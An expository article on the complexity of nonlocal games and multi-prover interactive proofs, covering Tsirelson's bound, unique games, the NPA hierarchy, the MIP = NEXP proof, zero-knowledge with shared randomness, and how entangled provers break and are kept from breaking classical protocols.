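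For the other direction, take matrices γ<sub>1</sub>, γ<sub>2</sub>, … that each square to the identity and whose products change sign when the order is swapped, so that γ<sub>1</sub>γ<sub>2</sub> = −γ<sub>2</sub>γ<sub>1</sub>. Alice adds the γ's together, weighted by the coordinates of *u<sub>x</sub>*. When this sum is squared, the cross terms cancel and leave the identity, so the sum describes a valid measurement with two outcomes. Bob does the same with *v<sub>y</sub>* and the transposed matrices. If they share a maximally entangled state, which generalises the two-qubit state from the CHSH strategy, their answers have the required *E<sub>xy</sub>*. Each needs at most *m* qubits.

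The inner products of all 2*m* vectors form a square matrix with 1s on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, and every real symmetric matrix with these two properties comes from some set of unit vectors. The problem is therefore to maximise a linear function of the entries of a real symmetric matrix with these properties. This is a semidefinite program, which a computer can solve to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Cleve and colleagues derived this algorithm from Tsirelson's theorem.

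For CHSH, the program maximises *u*<sub>0</sub> · (*v*<sub>0</sub> + *v*<sub>1</sub>) + *u*<sub>1</sub> · (*v*<sub>0</sub> − *v*<sub>1</sub>). The best choice points *u*<sub>0</sub> along *v*<sub>0</sub> + *v*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>1</sub> along *v*<sub>0</sub> − *v*<sub>1</sub>, which gives the sum of their lengths. The squares of these lengths add up to 4, so their sum is largest when both equal √2, and the maximum is 2√2, which is Tsirelson's bound again.

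Classical players correspond to vectors with a single coordinate, which can only be +1 or −1, and this restriction makes the problem hard. According to Qin and Yao, it is NP-hard to approximate the classical value of XOR games to within any factor above 11/12. Entanglement thus makes the players stronger and their best strategy easier to find. A verifier that uses only XOR games in a one-round proof with entangled provers cannot check any problem outside EXP, because a computer can solve the exponentially large semidefinite program in exponential time.

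### Unique games

In a unique game, for every question pair, each answer from one player wins with exactly one answer from the other. XOR games are unique games with two possible answers. A program can easily check whether classical players can win a unique game every time. If they can, their answer to one question determines their answers to all the questions connected to it, so the program only has to try each of the Δ possible answers to the first question. This method fails when the best strategy loses on even a small share of the question pairs, because it doesn't identify which rules to ignore.

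In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that this case is hard. His Unique Games Conjecture states that for any small ε and δ, there is a number of answers for which it is NP-hard to tell games with classical value at least 1 − ε from games with value at most δ. According to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), Khot was trying to understand how hard it is to colour a graph when given more colours than necessary. If the conjecture is true, it also determines how well any efficient algorithm can do on a large family of problems that involve satisfying as many constraints as possible.

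The same conjecture for entangled players is false unless every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm (P = NP). Kempe, Regev and Toner found a polynomial-time algorithm, also based on convex optimisation, that estimates to within a factor of 6 the probability that the best entangled players lose a unique game. If the game's value is either at least 99% or at most 50%, these players lose at most 1% of the time in the first case and at least 50% in the second, so an estimate within a factor of 6 is enough to tell the two cases apart.

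The strongest proven results for classical players concern slightly looser games. In a 2-to-1 game, each of Bob's answers wins with up to two of Alice's. Dinur, Khot, Kindler, Minzer and Safra proved a version of the conjecture for these games, a result that the 2018 article describes as halfway to the full conjecture. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) proves that when each of Bob's answers wins with up to four of Alice's, it is NP-hard to tell games of value exactly 1 from games of value close to 0.

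On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, including a claimed proof of the full Unique Games Conjecture. According to Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, the theorem covers every ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, and the manuscript comes with 475 files of code that cover the full statement in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Xie did not compile the code, however, and nobody had peer-reviewed the manuscript. The next day, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was fairly confident that the proof was right but thought that no human yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has spent much of her career on the conjecture, told him that the paper used earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not apply.

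The Lean code is substantial evidence, but someone has to check that it compiles and that its formal statement matches the paper's claim. On 12 November 2026, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* reported that nobody had yet done these checks systematically for many of the OpenAI papers, though it gave no reason to expect them to fail. In about 38 of the 290 papers that came with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. The Unique Games proof therefore remains a claim, though it has more support than an unchecked manuscript would. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026), also from October, still treats the hardness of unique games as a conjecture.

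### General entangled games: approaching the value from both sides

For games outside these special classes, a program can search for good entangled strategies. It starts with a finite grid of states and measurements on the smallest quantum systems, then moves on to larger systems and finer grids. Each strategy it finds gives a lower bound on the entangled value, and the best bound gets arbitrarily close to that value as the search continues. The search never shows how close the bound is, because a better strategy might need a larger system than any tried so far.

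Upper bounds come from a method that Navascués, Pironio and Acín published in 2008, known by their initials as the NPA hierarchy. It ignores the size of the quantum system and looks only at averages that every quantum strategy must produce. For a game with two questions and two answers per player, take the vectors *A*<sub>0</sub>ψ, *A*<sub>1</sub>ψ, *B*<sub>0</sub>ψ and *B*<sub>1</sub>ψ and write all their inner products in a table, called the moment matrix:

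$$\Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}1&s&E_{00}&E_{01}\\ s&1&E_{10}&E_{11}\\ E_{00}&E_{10}&1&t\\ E_{01}&E_{11}&t&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The numbers *E<sub>xy</sub>* describe the players' behaviour. The entry *s* is the average of *A*<sub>0</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub>, or its real part if it is complex, and *t* is the same for Bob. Each player answers only one question per round, so playing the game cannot measure *s* or *t*, and the program treats them as free variables. The table consists of inner products, so it has no negative eigenvalues. The first level of the hierarchy maximises the winning probability over all tables that meet this condition.

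The PR box fails this test for every choice of *s* and *t*. It has *E*<sub>00</sub> = *E*<sub>01</sub> = *E*<sub>10</sub> = 1, and unit vectors with inner product 1 are equal, so all four vectors would have to be the same. But *E*<sub>11</sub> = −1 requires *A*<sub>1</sub>ψ and *B*<sub>1</sub>ψ to point in opposite directions. For XOR games, the first level is the same semidefinite program as Tsirelson's, so it gives the exact value.

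In other games, the moment matrix has one row for the identity and one for each projection *A<sub>x</sub><sup>a</sup>* and *B<sub>y</sub><sup>b</sup>*. The entry in row *A<sub>x</sub><sup>a</sup>* and column *B<sub>y</sub><sup>b</sup>* is the probability *p*(*a*, *b* | *x*, *y*). The program also imposes the rules that projections obey. For example, projections for different answers to the same question multiply to zero, and the projections for all answers to one question add up to the identity. Some matrices satisfy these conditions even though no quantum strategy produces them, so the first level may give a bound that is too high.

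Higher levels add rows for products of two projections, then three, and so on. They require two entries to be equal whenever the rules make the corresponding products equal. Every quantum strategy satisfies the constraints at every level, so each level gives an upper bound, and the bounds never rise from one level to the next. However, the matrix grows exponentially with the level.

The bounds converge to the commuting-operator value. If a behaviour passes every level, the infinite table of averages is enough to reconstruct a quantum state and measurements for both players. The table's conditions require Alice's measurements to commute with Bob's, but do not require the shared system to split into a part for each player. The reconstruction therefore gives a commuting-operator strategy, which may have no entangled counterpart.

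A program could run both procedures side by side and stop once the two bounds were close enough. This would work for every game whose entangled and commuting values are the same, although the running time can't be known in advance. Since the halting problem reduces to approximating entangled values, no program can approximate them for all games, so the two values must differ for some games. For these games the bounds never meet, and the bounds computed so far never show whether the gap is permanent or closing slowly. Ji and colleagues constructed a game with entangled value below 1/2 and commuting value 1. Lin puts the size of its question and answer sets at around 10<sup>20</sup>, far too large for an experiment. Lin also proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given game has equal values or values that differ by more than a fixed amount, even if every game it is given is one of these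 two kinds.

### Noisy entanglement

The undecidability result allows players to share as many perfect entangled states as they like. Qin and Yao also let players share any number of states, but gave every state a fixed amount of noise. In their basic case, each pair of quantum systems is perfectly entangled with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise replaced by two unrelated random systems. They proved that for any game and any desired accuracy, one can calculate a number of pairs that is enough to come within that accuracy of the best the players could do with unlimited pairs. A computer can therefore approximate the value by searching only strategies that use up to that many pairs.

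Noise has this effect because it weakens correlations that depend on many pairs. Each measurement is a sum of terms that involve different numbers of pairs, and noise multiplies the contribution of a term involving *k* pairs by at most (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 10% noise and 50 pairs, this factor is about 0.005, so only terms with few pairs matter. If the remaining terms are spread thinly over many pairs, they behave much like normally distributed random variables, which the players can imitate with a limited number of pairs. But no single limit can work for all noise levels, because it would also apply to perfect states and make the noiseless value computable.

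Players cannot get around the noise by turning many noisy entangled pairs into a few good ones, because doing so requires communication. Kundu and Lalonde (2026), in *Non-local games and communication complexity with noisy entanglement*, showed that when the pairs are noisy enough but can still yield good ones, players must exchange a number of bits proportional to *n* to produce *n* nearly perfect pairs. They also cite recent work showing that for certain noisy pairs of qubits, approximating the value of a game is NP-complete, as it is for players with only shared randomness.

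Kundu and Lalonde also bounded the value of the CHSH game without restricting the players' measurements. Let μ be the probability that a pair is perfect. The usual strategy on one noisy pair wins with probability ½ + μ/(2√2), and no strategy on any number of pairs can win with probability above

$$\min\left\{\frac12+\frac{1}{4\sqrt{1-\mu^2}},\ \frac12+\frac{\sqrt{1+\mu}}{4}\right\}$$

At μ = 0.9 the value lies between about 0.818 and 0.845. An earlier 2026 result proved that the usual strategy is the best possible, but only for measurements whose two outcomes are equally likely on a completely random system. Without that restriction, nobody knows whether combining several noisy pairs would help.

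The upper bound is not exact at high noise. When μ is 1/3 or less, the pairs are no longer entangled, so the value must be 3/4, but the formula gives about 0.765 at μ = 1/3. The usual strategy beats 3/4 only when μ exceeds about 0.707. At μ = 1/2, players can win 75% of the time without using their entangled pairs, and the bound does not rule out using the pairs to win up to 78.9% of the time.

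## Shared randomness and why MIP stays equal to NEXP

Players whose noisy pairs are no longer entangled have only shared random numbers left, and shared random numbers never raise a game's value. As before, each value of λ, the players' random numbers, gives them two fixed lists of answers. Let *W*(λ) be their chance of winning with those lists. Their overall chance of winning is an average of the numbers *W*(λ), and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it:

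$$\sum_\lambda q(\lambda)\,W(\lambda)\;\le\;\max_\lambda W(\lambda)$$

So at least one string does as well as the average over all strings, and the provers lose nothing by agreeing on that string in advance. The same argument covers conversations with many rounds, because once λ is fixed, each prover's next message depends only on what the verifier has sent it so far. Ben-Or and colleagues gave their provers an infinitely long shared random tape and still treated the best provers as deterministic functions.

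The argument requires λ to be independent of the questions. Otherwise the distribution of questions would depend on λ, and *W*(λ) would no longer measure how well a strategy does in the actual game. Suppose the shared string contains a bit that matches Alice's question in the CHSH game 90% of the time. Alice always answers 0, and Bob answers with the AND of that bit and his own question. They lose only when Bob's question is 1 and the bit is wrong, so they win 95% of the time without communicating.

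The argument allows unlimited planning, so the players may choose their lists after studying the game, and the lists may be exponentially long. It holds whether they store the lists as a printed table, a program or the weights of an AI model.

### Why NEXP is enough

Since fixed lists are as good as any strategy, they can serve as a written proof. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, used this to show that several provers cannot prove anything outside NEXP. A verifier that runs for *n<sup>k</sup>* steps on an input of length *n* cannot write a question longer than *n<sup>k</sup>* bits, so there are fewer than 2<sup>*n<sup>k</sup>*+1</sup> possible questions. If there are several rounds, the question includes everything the verifier has already sent to that prover.

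The written proof is a table with an answer to every possible question. To check it, a computer runs the verifier once for each of the 2<sup>*n<sup>k</sup>*</sup> possible sequences of coin tosses, looks up the answers in the table, and accepts the table if the verifier accepts for more than half of the sequences. This works because some table makes the verifier accept almost every time if the claim is true, and every table makes it accept only rarely if the claim is false. The check takes exponential time, which NEXP allows.

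### From many constraints to one sum

The harder direction is to show that a polynomial-time verifier can check every problem in NEXP. Fortnow and colleagues had given a reason to doubt this. They constructed an imaginary black box such that, if the verifier and the provers could all consult it, no set of provers could prove certain simple claims. A proof that treats computations as black boxes would work in that setting too, so any successful proof has to use the individual steps of a computation.

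Babai, Fortnow and Lund found such a proof in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. They first translated the claim into constraints on 2<sup>*s*</sup> variables, where *s* grows polynomially with the input length. Each variable is named by a string *b* of *s* bits, and an assignment *A* gives it a value *A*(*b*) of 0 or 1. Each constraint involves three variables and has its own *m*-bit label *w*, which includes their names *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub>. The claim is true exactly when some assignment satisfies all 2<sup>*m*</sup> constraints. A short formula describes what each constraint requires, so the verifier can work out any single constraint quickly.

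Checking constraints at random does not work, because a false claim might break only one of them. With *m* = 300 there are about 10<sup>90</sup> constraints, so the verifier would almost certainly miss the broken one.

The verifier therefore turns the logic into arithmetic. It replaces "P and Q" by the product of P and Q, and "not P" by 1 − P. This gives a polynomial *f* that equals 0 when a constraint holds and 1 when it does not. All the constraints hold, and all the values of *A* are 0 or 1, exactly when

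$$\sum_{w}\Big[f\big(w,A(b_1),A(b_2),A(b_3)\big)^2+\big(A(b_1)\,(A(b_1)-1)\big)^2\Big]=0$$

where *w* runs over all strings of *m* bits. Every term is a square, so a positive term cannot cancel against a negative one. The verifier now has to check only one equation, though its left-hand side has exponentially many terms.

### Checking the sum

The sum-check method, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had developed shortly before, lets a prover convince the verifier of such a total. The verifier replaces the variables with random numbers one at a time. To see how this catches a false total, let *h*(*u*, *v*) = *uv* + *v*. Its values for the four choices of bits *u* and *v* are 0, 1, 0 and 2, so the total is 3. Suppose the prover claims it is 4.

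The verifier first asks for the sum over *v* alone, as a polynomial in *u*. The correct answer is *u* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, not the 4 that the prover claimed. The prover therefore has to send another polynomial, such as 2*u* + 1, whose values add up to 4. The verifier then picks a random number between 0 and 99 for *u*, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 15 there, but the correct value is 8. Next the verifier asks for *h*(7, *v*) as a polynomial in *v*. The correct answer is 8*v*, but the prover needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 15, so it might send 15*v*. The verifier picks *v* = 3. The prover's polynomial gives 45, but the verifier computes *h*(7, 3) = 24 itself and rejects.

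The prover goes undetected only if one of the random numbers is a point where its false polynomial agrees with the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree on at most *d* points. With *m* variables and *N* numbers to choose from, the prover's chance of going undetected is therefore at most *dm*/*N*, or 2% in the example. The method takes *m* rounds, so the verifier needs 300 rounds to check a sum with 10<sup>90</sup> terms.

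At the end, the verifier has to evaluate one term of the sum at a random point. The names *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub> are then strings of numbers between 0 and *N* − 1 instead of strings of bits, so *A* needs values at those points too. The sum-check also needs those values to follow a polynomial of low degree. Babai and colleagues extended *A* to a multilinear function, meaning one that changes at a constant rate when a single coordinate varies and the others stay fixed:

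$$\tilde A(x_1,\dots,x_s)=\sum_{\beta\in\{0,1\}^s}A(\beta)\prod_{i=1}^{s}\ell_{\beta_i}(x_i),\qquad \ell_0(x)=1-x,\quad \ell_1(x)=x$$

For any *s*, exactly one multilinear function agrees with *A* on all *s*-bit strings. If *s* = 1, it is the straight line through *A*(0) and *A*(1).

The extension also makes differences between assignments easy to find. If two assignments differ in just one of their 2<sup>*s*</sup> values, their extensions differ at a fraction (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*s*</sup> of all points. With *s* = 100 and *N* = 10,000, they differ at 99% of points.

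### Testing the table

Suppose the values of the extended function are stored in an enormous table, and the verifier can look up any entry. A cheating prover might fill the table with numbers that do not come from a multilinear function, and then the sum-check would prove nothing. The verifier reads too few entries to notice a few wrong ones, but it can check that the table is close to some multilinear function.

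A function is multilinear exactly when it is linear along every line parallel to an axis. The verifier picks random lines in each axis direction, looks up the table's values at several random points on each, and rejects if the values on any line do not fit a linear function. Babai and colleagues proved that a table with a good chance of passing this test agrees with a multilinear function *g* at all but a small fraction of points.

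Their proof builds *g* from lower-dimensional slices of the table, and the main difficulty is to stop errors from piling up. Suppose the table agrees with *g* on at least half of the points and is nearly straight along almost every line. At a typical point of disagreement on such a line, the table and *g* follow two different straight-line graphs. These cross at most once, so the table and *g* disagree almost everywhere on that line. Points of disagreement therefore tend to fill whole lines in every direction. But for any set of at most half the points, many points outside it share a line with one of its members. Both can hold only if the table and *g* disagree on very few points.

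Those few errors hardly matter, because the sum-check ends by reading the table at only three points, each of them random. Unless the table is wrong at one of those points, passing the check shows that the equation holds for *g*. The values of *g* on the strings of bits are then an assignment that satisfies every constraint, so the claim is true.

### Forcing the provers to answer from one table

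A single prover can choose its later answers based on earlier questions, so it need not behave like a fixed table. In the line test, it could give arbitrary values for the first two points on a line, then calculate the rest to fit the straight line through those values, and it would pass every time.

With two provers, the verifier can prevent this. It runs the whole protocol with the first prover, then picks one of its questions about the table at random and asks the second prover the same question. The second prover receives a single point and does not know which line it came from or what else the verifier asked. Its answer can depend only on that point, so its answers form a fixed table.

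If the first prover answers any of its *q* table questions differently from this table, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/*q*. If it always follows the table, it can do no better than a prover whose table the verifier reads directly, and the verifier almost always rejects a false claim. With 1,000 table questions, cheating provers may pass a single run 99.9% of the time. Their chance of passing 10,000 runs in sequence is below one in 20,000, provided the protocol's other errors are negligible. The provers could talk to each other between runs, because the limit on each run holds whatever happened in the earlier ones.

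A prover could also learn something about the other conversation from the order and timing of the verifier's messages. Babai and colleagues prevented this by fixing in advance a schedule that depends only on the length of the input. Entangled provers pose a more serious threat, since their answers need not come from any fixed table. Ito and Vidick (2012) showed in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* that a verifier can overcome this threat.

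The check works because the two provers' questions are correlated: the second prover's question is always one that the first has also received. In *On the role of shared randomness in two prover proof systems*, Bellare, Feige and Kilian (1995) showed that this correlation is essential. They studied a more symmetric model with two verifiers and found that its power is NEXP if the verifiers share random numbers and only PSPACE if they do not. With one prover, a verifier can verify just as much when it sends the prover only its coin tosses. They concluded that this does not hold for two provers unless PSPACE equals NEXP.

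Together, the two directions prove that MIP = NEXP. It follows that coin tosses let a verifier with two provers check more problems, because without them it could check only problems in NP, and NEXP is known to be larger than NP. Nobody has proved the same for a single prover, because that would require proving that PSPACE is larger than NP.

Even with the theorem, honest provers may find it hard to compute a good table. For problems in EXP, exponential time is enough, because a computation without guesses has only one possible record, which each prover can work out separately. A problem in NEXP may have many satisfying assignments, and both provers must use the same one. They can choose the first in alphabetical order, but the best method Babai and colleagues knew for finding it needs exponential time and a solver for NP problems.

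### Where honest provers need shared randomness

Shared random numbers cannot help provers convince the verifier, but honest provers need them to keep the proof zero-knowledge. A proof is zero-knowledge if an efficient program, called a simulator, can produce conversations with the same probabilities as the real ones without help from the provers. The averaging argument does not apply to this property, because it finds one fixed string that makes the verifier accept at least as often, while secrecy depends on the verifier not knowing which string the provers have.

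Ben-Or and colleagues used shared randomness to let the provers commit to a bit, which means fixing it now and revealing it later. The provers share a random number *r*, which is 0, 1 or 2. To commit to a bit *m*, the verifier sends the first prover a random bit *c*, and the prover replies with

$$E=\begin{cases}m+r \pmod 3 & \text{if } c=0\\ m-r \pmod 3 & \text{if } c=1\end{cases}$$

To reveal the bit, the second prover sends *r*, and the verifier solves for *m*. Until then, *E* is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whatever *m* is, so the verifier learns nothing about *m* from it.

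The provers cannot easily change the bit after committing to it. Suppose *m* = 0 and *r* = 1, and the second prover wants the verifier to read the bit as 1. If *c* was 0, then *E* = 1 and the second prover has to claim that *r* was 0. If *c* was 1, then *E* = 2 and it has to claim that *r* was 2. The second prover never saw *c*, so it succeeds at most half the time, and committing to the same bit *n* times reduces its chance to 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. If the first prover could tell it *c*, the second prover could reveal either bit.

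With these commitments, the provers can show that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every vertex exactly once, without revealing the route. The first prover shuffles the vertex labels, then commits to the shuffling and to a table of which pairs of vertices share an edge. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, the second prover reveals the shuffling and the whole table, and the verifier checks that they match the graph. On tails, the second prover reveals only the entries along the cycle. If the graph has no such cycle, the provers cannot prepare for both outcomes without breaking a commitment. If the graph has one, the verifier sees either a random shuffling of a graph it already knows or a cycle with random labels, and it could have produced either on its own. The simulator can imitate the conversation because it knows *c*, which lets it open each commitment as 0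 or 1.

Any problem in NP can be turned into a question about Hamiltonian cycles, so this gives zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP. Ben-Or and colleagues also showed how to convert any multi-prover proof into a zero-knowledge one. With the theorem of Babai and colleagues, this means every problem in NEXP has a zero-knowledge proof that relies on no unproven assumption.

Bellare and colleagues showed that provers who share no randomness can give zero-knowledge proofs only for problems that a randomized polynomial-time computer could solve with the help of a solver for NP. Theorists believe this class is much smaller than NEXP. The limit holds even if the simulator only has to come very close to the real probabilities.

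The shared string can be very short. *Low communication 2-prover zero-knowledge proofs for NP* (Dwork, Feige and colleagues, 1993) gives a protocol for 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas. Its questions and shared string grow only logarithmically with the size of the formula, and each answer is a few bits long. The provers hide each true-or-false value by splitting it into three random bits whose XOR equals it, so the verifier learns nothing about the value from seeing two of them.

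With communication this short, provers who share no randomness can give zero-knowledge proofs only for problems that a randomized computer can solve quickly. Their answers would be independent, so a program could run the simulator many times to estimate how each prover answers each question, and then calculate how often the verifier would accept.

Dwork and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the length of the shared string. With *r* shared bits, no other randomness and *c* possible answers, a prover's answers to a question form a list of 2<sup>*r*</sup> entries, one for each shared string. There are at most *c*<sup>2<sup>*r*</sup></sup> such lists, which is only 16 for two shared bits and yes-or-no answers. If there are few enough, a program can use the simulator to group questions that the provers treat alike, and so turn the formula into a shorter one that is satisfiable exactly when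 the original is. Repeating this would solve 3-SAT efficiently. Unless that is possible, the number of shared bits must grow at least in proportion to log log *n* for a formula with *n* variables. They did not know whether the logarithmic length in their own protocol could be reduced to that limit. A constant number of shared bits is enough if the proof only has to be zero-knowledge against a verifier that follows the rules.

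## Keeping classical protocols sound when provers share entanglement

Babai and colleagues' two-prover check relies on the provers answering from a fixed table, which entangled provers need not do. On a small puzzle called the magic square, they can defeat the check completely.

### The magic square game

The players claim to have filled a three-by-three grid with 0s and 1s so that every row contains an even number of 1s and every column an odd number. No such grid exists, because the total number of 1s would be even when added up by rows but odd when added up over the three odd columns.

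In the usual version of the game, the verifier sends Alice a random row and Bob a random column. Each fills in the three cells of their line according to its parity rule, and they win if they put the same bit in the cell where the lines cross. Classical players answer from fixed lists, so Alice's three rows form a grid that obeys the row rule, and Bob's three columns form a grid that obeys the column rule. No single grid can obey both rules, so the two grids differ in at least one of the nine cells. The best classical strategies differ in exactly one cell and win with probability 8/9, the value that Ito and Vidick give. Cleve and colleagues use a version in which Alice fills in a row or a column and Bob fills in one cell of it, which gives 18 question pairs and a classical value of 17/18.

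Entangled players win both versions every time. They share two pairs of qubits, each in the state

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|01\rangle-|10\rangle\big)$$

Their measurements use the Pauli matrices *X*, *Y* and *Z*. Each of these squares to the identity and has outcomes +1 and −1, and the product of any two of them changes sign when the order is swapped. Each cell of the grid has its own measurement, in which the first matrix acts on the player's first qubit and the second on the other:

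| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | *X* ⊗ *Y* | *Y* ⊗ *X* | *Z* ⊗ *Z* |
| **Row 2** | *Y* ⊗ *Z* | *Z* ⊗ *Y* | *X* ⊗ *X* |
| **Row 3** | *Z* ⊗ *X* | *X* ⊗ *Z* | *Y* ⊗ *Y* |

A player measures the cells of their line and writes 0 for the outcome +1 and 1 for −1. The player can make all three measurements together because measurements in the same line commute: when two of them are swapped, any sign changes from the two qubits cancel. The three matrices in a row multiply to the identity, so the outcomes multiply to +1 and the row has an even number of 1s. The three in a column multiply to minus the identity, so the column has an odd number of 1s.

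The players also agree on the cell they share. If both measure the same Pauli matrix on the two halves of one entangled pair, they always get opposite outcomes. Each cell involves two pairs, so the two reversals cancel. The measurements for two cells that share no row or column do not commute, so a player cannot measure all nine cells at once and write down a complete grid in advance.

This strategy breaks a natural two-prover proof for 3-SAT. In that proof the verifier sends Alice a random clause, which is a condition on three variables such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", and sends Bob one of its variables. Alice must give values that satisfy the clause, and Bob's value must match hers. Each of the magic square's six parity rules can be written as four clauses, giving 24 in total. No assignment satisfies all 24, so classical provers fail on at least one of the 72 question pairs, but entangled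 provers always pass.

Cleve and colleagues pointed out that the example also defeats the general technique of sending the second prover one of the first prover's questions. Since Babai and colleagues relied on that technique, their proof that a verifier can check every problem in NEXP does not carry over to entangled provers. Entangled provers can also cheat in the graph-colouring game. Cleve and colleagues describe a graph with 32,768 vertices that cannot be coloured with 16 colours, although entangled provers can always pass the verifier's checks for such a colouring.

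Perfect cheating of this kind requires at least one player to give answers longer than one bit. Cleve and colleagues proved that if two entangled players can win a game with one-bit answers every time, classical players can too. (Their 2010 text contains a new proof, because a lemma in the 2004 version was false.)

### XOR proofs

One-bit answers do not make a proof safe, however, because a proof can also fail when entanglement merely closes the gap between true and false claims. An XOR proof turns each claim into an XOR game, with value at least *c* if the claim is true and at most *s* if it is false. Cleve and colleagues derived from work by Johan Håstad that with classical provers, XOR proofs cover all of NEXP when

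$$c=\tfrac{12}{16},\qquad s=\tfrac{11}{16}+\varepsilon,\qquad 0<\varepsilon<\tfrac1{16}$$

With entangled provers, the semidefinite program for XOR games limits these proofs to EXP, whatever *c* and *s* are. Wehner, in *Entanglement in Interactive Proof Systems with Binary Answers*, found a tighter limit by replacing the two provers with a single quantum one. The verifier prepares a superposition of the two questions,

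$$\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle|0,x\rangle+|1\rangle|1,y\rangle\big)$$

The verifier keeps the first qubit and sends the rest to the prover. An honest prover multiplies the first part of the superposition by (−1)<sup>*a*</sup> and the second by (−1)<sup>*b*</sup>, then returns the system. The relative sign of the two parts is now (−1)<sup>*a*⊕*b*</sup>, so the verifier can measure *a*⊕*b*. A cheating prover's best strategy is to choose a unit vector for each question, and its chance of success depends on the inner products of these vectors. By Tsirelson's theorem, the same is true of two entangled players, so the single prover does exactly as well as they do.

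Researchers later showed that every proof with one quantum prover and two messages lies in PSPACE. At the thresholds 12/16 and 11/16 + ε, XOR proofs can therefore verify at most PSPACE when the provers share entanglement, compared with NEXP when they don't. Entanglement never lowers a game's value, so true claims are still accepted with probability at least 12/16. Unless PSPACE equals NEXP, this means entangled provers can get some false claims accepted with probability above 11/16 + ε.

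### Checking answers with a third prover

Adding a third player can remove the advantage that entanglement gives two players. *Quantum Proofs* (Vidick and Watrous, 2016) discusses a three-player version of the CHSH game in which the verifier randomly picks one player to act as Alice and another as Bob, and ignores the third. The entangled value falls from 0.854 to 3/4, the classical value.

To see why, fix the player who is cast as Alice. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the answers of the three players, written as +1 or −1, with a subscript for the question, where *B* and *C* are the answers the other two give when cast as Bob. For any such numbers, *a*(*b* + *c*) is at most 1 + *bc*, and *a*(*b* − *c*) is at most 1 − *bc*. If angle brackets stand for averages, it follows that

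$$\langle A_0B_0\rangle+\langle A_0C_1\rangle\le 1+\langle B_0C_1\rangle,\qquad \langle A_1B_0\rangle-\langle A_1C_1\rangle\le 1-\langle B_0C_1\rangle$$

By the no-signalling condition, ⟨*B*<sub>0</sub>*C*<sub>1</sub>⟩ cannot depend on Alice's question, so it is the same in both inequalities. Adding the inequalities cancels it and leaves a sum of at most 2. Exchanging *B* and *C* gives the same limit for the remaining four terms. The values of *S* for the two pairs therefore sum to at most 4, so their average is at most 2, the classical limit. Physicists call this trade-off monogamy. The more strongly Alice's answers are correlated with Bob's, the less they can be correlated with a third player's.

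*Entangled games are hard to approximate* (Kempe, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2007) uses a third prover to protect any one-round, two-prover game against entangled provers. The verifier plays the original game with two provers, picks one of them at random, sends the third prover the same question and requires the same answer. Honest provers can pass this check by answering from lists prepared in advance.

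The check works because it limits how much a measurement can disturb the shared state. Suppose Bob and the third prover, Charlie, always give the same answer to question *y*. Charlie's measurement then reveals Bob's answer without acting on the systems that Alice and Bob hold. If Bob then measures for *y*, he learns nothing new, and the state he shares with Alice stays as it was. He can therefore measure for *y*, then for another question, and still get the answer he would have given to each question alone. Alice and Bob could measure for every question this way before the game and write down their answers, which turns their entangled strategy into two prepared lists.

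If the provers pass the check only most of the time, each measurement disturbs the state slightly, and the errors build up along the list. Crépeau, Massenet and colleagues, in *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP*, state the resulting bound for symmetric games, where |*Q*| is the number of questions a prover may receive. If entangled provers can win the three-prover game with probability above 1 − ε, classical provers can win the original game with probability above

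$$1-\varepsilon-12\,|Q|\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

For a game with 100 questions and a classical value of 0.9, the bound guarantees only that entangled provers lose the three-prover game at least about seven times in a billion rounds. They may lose far more often.

This was enough to prove the first hardness results for games written out in full. Kempe and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to tell three-player games of entangled value 1 from those whose value is below 1 by an amount that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. *Generalized Tsirelson Inequalities, Commuting-Operator Provers, and Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems* (Ito and colleagues, 2007) extended the technique to one-bit answers and to commuting-operator provers.

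The bound is too weak for NEXP, whose proofs involve exponentially many questions. A polynomial-time verifier cannot repeat a test often enough to catch provers who may lose only once in exponentially many rounds. For years the best known result for MIP\* was that it contains PSPACE, which a verifier can already handle with one prover.

### The multilinearity test

Ito and Vidick overcame this problem in 2012 by using the structure of the table that Babai and colleagues asked their provers to hold. The table contains the values of a multilinear function *g* at points with *n* coordinates. The verifier tests three provers in one of two ways, with equal probability:

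- It sends all three the same random point and requires equal answers.
- It sends them three points that differ only in one randomly chosen coordinate, and requires the three answers to lie on a straight line.

Each prover receives a uniformly random point in both tests, so it cannot tell which one the verifier is using.

Babai and colleagues had shown that a fixed table that nearly always passes such a test is close to a multilinear function. The corresponding result for entangled provers is harder to state, because provers who share random numbers could choose a new multilinear function in every round. They would still pass the test, even though each prover's answer to any given question could be completely random.

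Ito and Vidick proved that three entangled provers who nearly always pass the verifier's test behave almost as if each one measures its part of the shared state to get a complete multilinear function *g*, then answers question *x* with *g*(*x*). The measurement is the same for every question, and all three provers get the same *g* with high probability. They could therefore make the measurement before the game starts, so the entanglement gives them no advantage over shared randomness.

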